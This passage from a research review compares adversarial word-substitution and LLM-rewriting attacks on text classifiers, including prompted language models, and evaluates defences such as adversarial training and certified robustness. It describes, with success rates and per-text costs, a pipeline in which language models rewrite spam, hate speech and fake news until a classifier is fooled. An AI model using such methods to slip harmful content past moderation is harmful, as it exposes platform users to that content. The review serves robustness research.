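| LSTM | 16.8 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 18.6 | 37.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 9.7 | 39.7 | 47.5 | 15.5 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8 | 88.7 | 62.2 | 34.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 16.1 | 93.5 | 44.1 | 21.8 | 52.6 |
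| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 3.9 | 46.2 | 32.1 | 6.5 | 29.6 |

Fine-tuning made more difference than the type of model. It lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5 on all five datasets, by about half or more on three. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 was harder to fool than BERT on every dataset except Yahoo, while the prompted Gemma 3 was easier to fool than BERT on all five. A prompted model has to infer the boundary between labels from the instruction instead of learning it from the dataset through fine-tuning, which probably leaves more texts close to the boundary.

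The Yahoo results for prompted models probably reflect unstable labels more than clever attacks. All eight attacks that Liang and colleagues tested on Yahoo succeeded at least 82% of the time, and PivotAttack changed about one word in a hundred. Yahoo has ten topics, and a question about the cost of a sports injury could belong to several of them.

When Liang and colleagues chose the set of words at random instead of searching for influential ones, success against the LSTM fell only from 50.6% to 46% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. They tested entailment only on BERT, and the attack succeeded on 25.8% of SNLI pairs and about half of MultiNLI pairs.

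Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, start from randomly altered texts, as Maheshwary and colleagues did, and then propose random changes to the altered words. Before querying the victim model, their attack scores each proposal for similarity, fluency and how often changes at that position have fooled the model before. It is more likely to test proposals with higher scores. The table gives results with 50 queries per MR sentence and 200 per Yelp review.

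| Victim model | MR success (%) | MR words changed (%) | Yelp success (%) | Yelp words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91 | 14.0 | 97 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA2-7b, prompted | 90 | 14.9 | 63 | 12.9 |
| Vicuna-7b, prompted | 97 | 11.4 | 75 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72 | 19.8 | 51 | 22.3 |

GPT-4o was the hardest model to fool, and the attack had to change about 34 words in an average Yelp review to succeed. Guo and colleagues give the model's identifier as GPT-4o-mini-tts, which belongs to a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear exactly which model they tested.

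These success rates measure the attack's random start, not its later refinements, because Guo and colleagues gave every label-only attack the same starting procedure. The attacks therefore succeeded equally often and differed only in the quality of their texts. Other attacks changed 31% to 35% of the words to fool GPT-4o.

The two studies report very different success rates for the 2020 label-only attack against BERT, though both ran it on MR with 100 queries. Liang and colleagues report 36.6%, and Guo and colleagues report 93.6%. The attack changed 5.3% of the words in Liang and colleagues' test, about one word in an average MR sentence, and 27.2% in Guo and colleagues'. This probably accounts for most of the difference in success rates.

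Different limits on how much an attack could change the text may also explain why prompted models looked weaker than BERT in one study and mostly stronger in the other. On Yelp, small changes fooled Gemma 3 four times as often as they fooled BERT, but LLaMA2, Vicuna and GPT-4o withstood heavy rewriting better than BERT did. Prompted models may be less certain about borderline texts but better at interpreting badly distorted ones. Testing this would require attacking the same models under both limits.

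### GPT-4o and human readers

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the texts that had fooled BERT, to check whether the texts had kept their meaning. The results also measure how well the attacks transfer from BERT to GPT-4o. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts per attack from MR and IMDB. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the volunteers gave the original label.

| Attack | MR, GPT-4o (%) | MR, readers (%) | IMDB, GPT-4o (%) | IMDB, readers (%) |
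|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only attack of 2020 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| LeapAttack | 65.5 | 67.5 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| LBA | 66.2 | 70.4 | 91.9 | 90.6 |

GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the unaltered MR sentences but only 66.2% of the altered ones. The readers agreed with the original labels of altered texts only slightly more often, so the drop does not by itself show a serious weakness in GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, because the readers saw texts from attacks with larger query limits, and similar averages do not prove that GPT-4o and the readers disagreed with the original labels on the same texts. But it suggests that the attacks changed the sentiment of many of the short texts that fooled both BERT and GPT-4o.

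GPT-4o rated only 38% of LBA's MR texts and 16% of its AG News texts as fully understandable.

Attacks with access to a model's probabilities may still do well against language models, as Belde and colleagues found with Llama 3. But they did not test whether readers would still give the altered reviews their original labels.

### Altered texts written by language models

A language model can also write the altered text. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Insight to Exploit* on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Their attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses language models in four roles: one explains the victim classifier's label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores its similarity to the original. If the classifier still gives the right label or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with that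 feedback, up to eight times.

Static Deceptor, a version that needs less compute, skips the explanation and uses the same instructions every time. Both attacks have access only to the victim's label and may rewrite whole sentences. The table gives their success rates in per cent when the same model was both attacker and victim.

| Dataset | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static |
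|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 63.5 | 74.0 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Other spam | 61.3 | 75.4 | 47.4 | 44.1 |
| Hate speech | 98.9 | 89.7 | 96.8 | 92.0 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Fake news | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 63.1 |

An earlier method, PromptAttack, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts from any of these datasets. It has a language model make edits from a fixed list, such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Sultana and colleagues take this as a sign that modern models withstand small changes. But PromptAttack does not adapt its edits to the victim's reasons for a label, so its low success rate is weak evidence of how well these models withstand substitutions that a search has chosen for their effect on the victim.

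With GPT-4o, the dynamic attack cost about 7 cents per text and the static attack cost 1.5 cents.

The rewritten texts transferred far better than word substitutions do. Those that fooled GPT-4o also fooled other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. For those that fooled Llama-3-70B, the range was 82% to 100%. On hate speech, both rates were 100%.

Such strong transfer is a reason for doubt, because we would also expect it if the texts were no longer hateful. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive than the originals. The spam often lost its links and phone numbers, though an attacker could put these back, and some of the fake news turned into fictional scenarios.

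The similarity scores did not prevent this because they also came from language models. Llama-3-70B, used as the judge, gave high scores to many of the static attack's spam messages, although they were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. This probably explains why the simpler static attack appeared to beat the dynamic one on spam.

### What synonyms do inside a language model

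*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how six kinds of edit affect language models internally. One kind replaced words with WordNet synonyms, chosen without regard to the damage they would do. The study tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5 on 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models did not classify anything, so the results are only indirectly relevant to attacks on classifiers.

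The table shows the effect on the smallest GPT-2. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Output change is the share of characters that differ between the model's continuations of the original and altered passages.

| Words replaced | Loss, synonyms | Loss, random words | Output change, synonyms | Output change, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.21 | 4.67 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
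| 30% | 5.43 | 7.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 6.07 | 8.56 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Synonyms did less damage than random words, but replacing 30% of the words with synonyms still raised perplexity from about 50 to 227. Some of this rise must come from the synonyms themselves, which are often rare or have the wrong sense, rather than from worse predictions of the rest of the passage.

Chan and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for the original and altered passages, layer by layer, and found that similarity generally fell as they replaced more words. This measure is hard to interpret for synonyms because a synonym can split into more tokens than the original word. Every later token then shifts position, and the comparison no longer matches the same words.

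They found a clearer result for replacements chosen to do damage. They used GPT-2's gradients to pick the vocabulary items that would raise the loss most, then compared them with random items at the same positions. The chosen items disrupted both the model's output and its internal activations more than the random ones did, and the effect on output appeared in all six models. The damage therefore depends on which replacements an attack chooses as well as how many it makes.

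## Whether defensive training makes models harder to fool

Adversarial training is a defence that trains a classifier on the texts that fool it. In studies of these attacks, researchers attack the texts in the training set, add the successful altered texts with their original labels, retrain the model, and attack it again. Six groups tried this and got conflicting results.

| Attack | Victim model, dataset | Texts added | Effect |
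|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | LSTM, IMDB | 1,000 | No gain |
| PWWS | Word CNN, IMDB | Up to 4,000 | Accuracy on altered texts rose as more were added |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | Not stated | After-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, SNLI | Not stated | After-attack accuracy rose from 4.0% to 8.3% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, MultiNLI | Not stated | After-attack accuracy rose from 7.9% to 23.1% |
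| Particle swarm | BiLSTM, SST-2 | 692 | Success rate fell from 93.8% to 90.9% |
| TextFooler, second test | BERT, MR | 7,382 | No significant change |
| TFAdjusted | BERT, MR | 825 | No significant change |

Even where retraining helped most, the model remained easy to fool, with BERT-Attack's success rate falling from 91% to 73%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed, going from 85.1% to 84.6%. Attacks on the retrained models also had to change more words. On MR, for example, TextFooler's modification rate rose from 16.7% to 21.0%.

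The PWWS result may come from an easier test. The study measured the retrained CNN's accuracy on altered texts, but does not report whether the attack generated new ones to fool the retrained model, as a real attacker would.

### Why the results conflict

In the test by Alzantot and colleagues, the retrained LSTM classified nearly all of the 1,000 added texts correctly but did no better when attacked on the test set. They attribute this to how varied their attack's changes are. The LSTM had probably just memorised the added texts, which gives little protection when a review can be altered in many other ways.

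Adding more adversarial texts to the training data does not by itself make a model harder to fool. Morris and colleagues, who ran the last two tests in the table, added 7,382 texts generated by TextFooler to 9,595 original training texts and found no gain in robustness.

The quality of the altered texts seems to matter too. When the particle-swarm group used only altered texts that they had checked by hand, the attack's success rate fell by 4.3 points instead of 2.9. In their human study, about 30% of the sentences altered to fool the BiLSTM had lost their original label. Training on such sentences with their original labels teaches the model mistakes. In the test by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler's texts slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences, and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. But TFAdjusted produced only 825 texts, perhaps too few to make BERT more robust.

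Training on one attack's texts may not protect against another. Training on PWWS texts lowered the success rate of PWWS by 3.5 points but did not help against the particle-swarm attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies this question, which it calls robustness transfer, in models that score texts, such as those that rank search results.

Chance may explain some of the gains. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each training set and found that robustness varied considerably between models, and even between epochs (passes through the training data) of the same model. They suggest that TextFooler's developers may have trained one model of each kind and happened to see an improvement. The particle-swarm figures look more reliable because the reported fall of 2.93 points in success rate must be an average, probably of three runs.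 With 1,000 test texts, the success rate in a single run can only change in steps of 0.1 points.

The most important cause is probably that all six groups made their altered texts only once, to fool the original model. Retraining corrects those errors, but the next attack searches for others. The remedy is to attack the current model throughout training, but this is slow. At BERT-Attack's 16 seconds per review, attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews would take more than four and a half days per epoch.

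Researchers have since developed gradient-based attacks that are fast enough to use during training. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares two defences that use such attacks, ATFL and ASCC. Under three of the attacks in this report, CNNs trained with these defences kept 64% to 76% accuracy on IMDB, while an ordinary CNN kept less than 3%. Both defences also change the training in other ways, so generating fresh adversarial examples during training may not account for the whole difference.

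Training on random substitutions can also help, if there are enough of them. Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered versions of every training text. Under their faster genetic attack, this raised a CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 7.9% to 35.2% and a simple model's accuracy on SNLI from 40.5% to 68.5%. Even with 64 versions per review, accuracy on IMDB stayed well below what their own defence achieved. SNLI hypotheses are much shorter than IMDB reviews, so a few random versions cover much more of the search space.

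### Proving robustness with interval bounds

Certified training aims to prove that no permitted substitution can change the model's prediction. A failed attack cannot prove this, because a better attack might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of texts that the model classifies correctly under every permitted substitution. Certified accuracy, the share of texts with a proof, is a lower limit.

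Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values that each number inside the network could take instead of checking every combination of words. In an invented example, the attacker may use any of three words, each represented by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a layer computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. A positive score means a positive review.

| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
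|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| great | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The method keeps only the range of each column, 0.5 to 0.8 for x₁ and 0.1 to 0.4 for x₂. To get the highest possible score, it takes the top of the range for a number with a positive weight and the bottom for one with a negative weight. For the lowest score it does the opposite:

highest = 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.0

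lowest = 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1

Since the lowest score is above zero, none of the three words can make the prediction negative. In a deeper network, these ranges become the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the final output.

The computed range is wider than the range of the real scores, which lie between 0.4 and 0.7, because no single word has both the highest x₁ and the lowest x₂. If the layer subtracted 0.7 instead of 0.5, the real scores would all still be positive, but the computed range would run from −0.1 to 0.8 and the proof would fail. This extra width can build up from layer to layer, so the method can prove almost nothing about an ordinary network.

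Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow. They minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest possible loss

where the loss measures the model's error, the second term comes from the ranges, and κ sets the balance between the two. They start with very narrow ranges for the words and widen them gradually. They also let the network adjust the word vectors before it computes the ranges, so that each group of substitutes fits into a smaller box. Without this adjustment, certified accuracy on IMDB never rose above 52.2%.

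The table gives accuracy in per cent for a CNN on IMDB and a simple model on SNLI.

| Training | IMDB, attacked | IMDB, certified | SNLI, attacked | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Random altered texts added | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

With interval bounds, the two limits are nearly equal, so even a perfect search over the same substitutes could hardly do better than the genetic attack. But this training lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI, and each epoch took two to four times as long. Checking the proofs for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

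### Proving robustness with random substitutions

Interval bounds require a separate formula for each kind of layer. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this with randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's outputs. To classify a text, SAFER makes many copies, replaces each word in each copy with one drawn at random from a list of related words, and chooses the label the model gives most often.

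If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, SAFER draws from the synonym's list instead. The two lists overlap, so many of the random copies could have come from either text. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of its list that word i has in common with any of its synonyms. However many words the attacker replaces, the share of copies with a given label can then change by at most

q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

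The leading label could lose q while the runner-up gains q, so the proof holds if the gap between them is more than 2q.

Suppose the model labels 80% of the copies positive and 20% negative. If the text has two replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, q is 0.145. The positive share cannot fall below 65.5%, so the label cannot change. With five replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.90, q rises to 0.41 and the proof fails. Because SAFER estimates the shares from a sample of copies, its guarantee has a small chance of error.

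Longer synonym lists overlap more but include less closely related words. On IMDB, increasing the maximum list length from 20 words to 100 raised a CNN's certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and barely affected its accuracy on unaltered reviews. With lists of up to 1,000 words, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.1% to 67.5%. SAFER builds the lists by following chains of synonyms, and long chains can reach words with quite different meanings.

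In the same test, interval bounds gave the CNN a certified accuracy of 79.7%. SAFER's main advantage is that it also works with BERT, for which it reached 87.4%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was only 24.9%, though that was still higher than the 14.0% from interval bounds.

### What the proofs leave out

Both proofs cover only the synonyms on a fixed list. Ye and colleagues listed words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and left attacks with unlisted words to future work, while TextFooler accepts words down to 0.5. This limit may explain SAFER's result under TextFooler in Bouri and Saoud's comparison, where its accuracy on IMDB was only 9.5%, slightly below the 10.3% of an undefended BERT. SAFER's certified accuracy of 87.4% may come from a differently trained model, but the two SAFER figures are compatible if TextFooler mostly used unlisted words.

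Certified training can encourage a model to rely on words that have no listed synonyms, since the attacker assumed in the proof cannot replace them. To address this, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the vocabulary of the counter-fitted embeddings before classifying a review. But many words within that vocabulary have no permitted neighbours either, so the incentive remains. An attacker with a different source of candidates, such as WordNet or BERT, could replace some of these words.

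### Growth Bound Matrices

In July 2025, Bouri and Saoud proposed a defence that limits how strongly a network's output can react to changes in its input. A Growth Bound Matrix M contains one number for each pair of an output i and an input j. The number is an upper limit, over all possible inputs, on how fast output i changes as input j changes. If an attack shifts each input j by δⱼ, output i can move by at most

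Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + … + Mᵢₙ|δₙ|

For example, if the limits are 2 and 0.5 and the inputs shift by 0.1 and 0.2, the output can move by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Training adds the sum of all the limits in M to the ordinary loss, so the network learns to keep them small. For a CNN, the limits come directly from the filter weights, which makes the method fast. Training a BiLSTM took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

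Bouri and Saoud tested the method on 1,000 texts per dataset. These are the accuracies of a CNN on IMDB, in per cent:

| Training | Unaltered | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |

The method matched interval bounds under attack without losing accuracy on unaltered reviews. On Yahoo! Answers, the CNN's accuracy was 72.8% on unaltered texts and 66% to 67% under attack. Results for a BiLSTM were similar. The method helped less with S4, a newer type of network that also reads texts in order. On IMDB, its accuracy was 49.4% under PWWS, 42.6% under the particle-swarm attack and 52.6% under TextFooler.

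These attacks were probably weaker than the original ones. Bouri and Saoud limited each word to eight neighbours within a fixed distance. The model trained with interval bounds did almost equally well against all three attacks, which suggests that the particle-swarm attack did not use HowNet's much looser substitutes.

They also tested the defence against TextFooler with its default settings, on 500 IMDB reviews. A classifier that took its word vectors from BERT was 90.6% accurate under attack, compared with 92.1% on unaltered reviews. The 10.3% for undefended BERT is an imperfect baseline, because the defended classifier seems to have used a frozen BERT with a smaller network on top. A fairer test would attack the same classifier trained without the penalty.

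Bouri and Saoud call the method certified, but their results include no proofs for individual texts. The 84.3% they describe as certified accuracy on IMDB is the accuracy under the particle-swarm attack. The matrix M also leaves out the final layer, which turns the network's features into a label. Halving all the features and doubling that layer's weights would halve the numbers in M without changing any predictions. Small numbers in M therefore don't guarantee robustness, and the evidence for the method comes from testing it against attacks.

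A June 2026 successor, *S-GBT*, has a similar problem. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud also penalise curvature, the rate at which the network's sensitivity changes. They add a curvature term to the limit on how far an output can move, and say this tightens the guarantees. But the old limit already holds for shifts of any size, so adding a positive term can only loosen it. If the new models are more robust, the reason must be the penalty's effect on training.

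They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, about 23.4 points more than the earlier method. That puts the earlier method at 67.3%, which is exactly the earlier CNN's accuracy under the particle-swarm attack, so the baseline is again not a certified figure. No model in the 2025 comparison exceeded 75% on that dataset even without an attack, and certified accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy on unaltered texts. Unless the new models are far more accurate overall, the two studies must have used different versions of the task or different measures.
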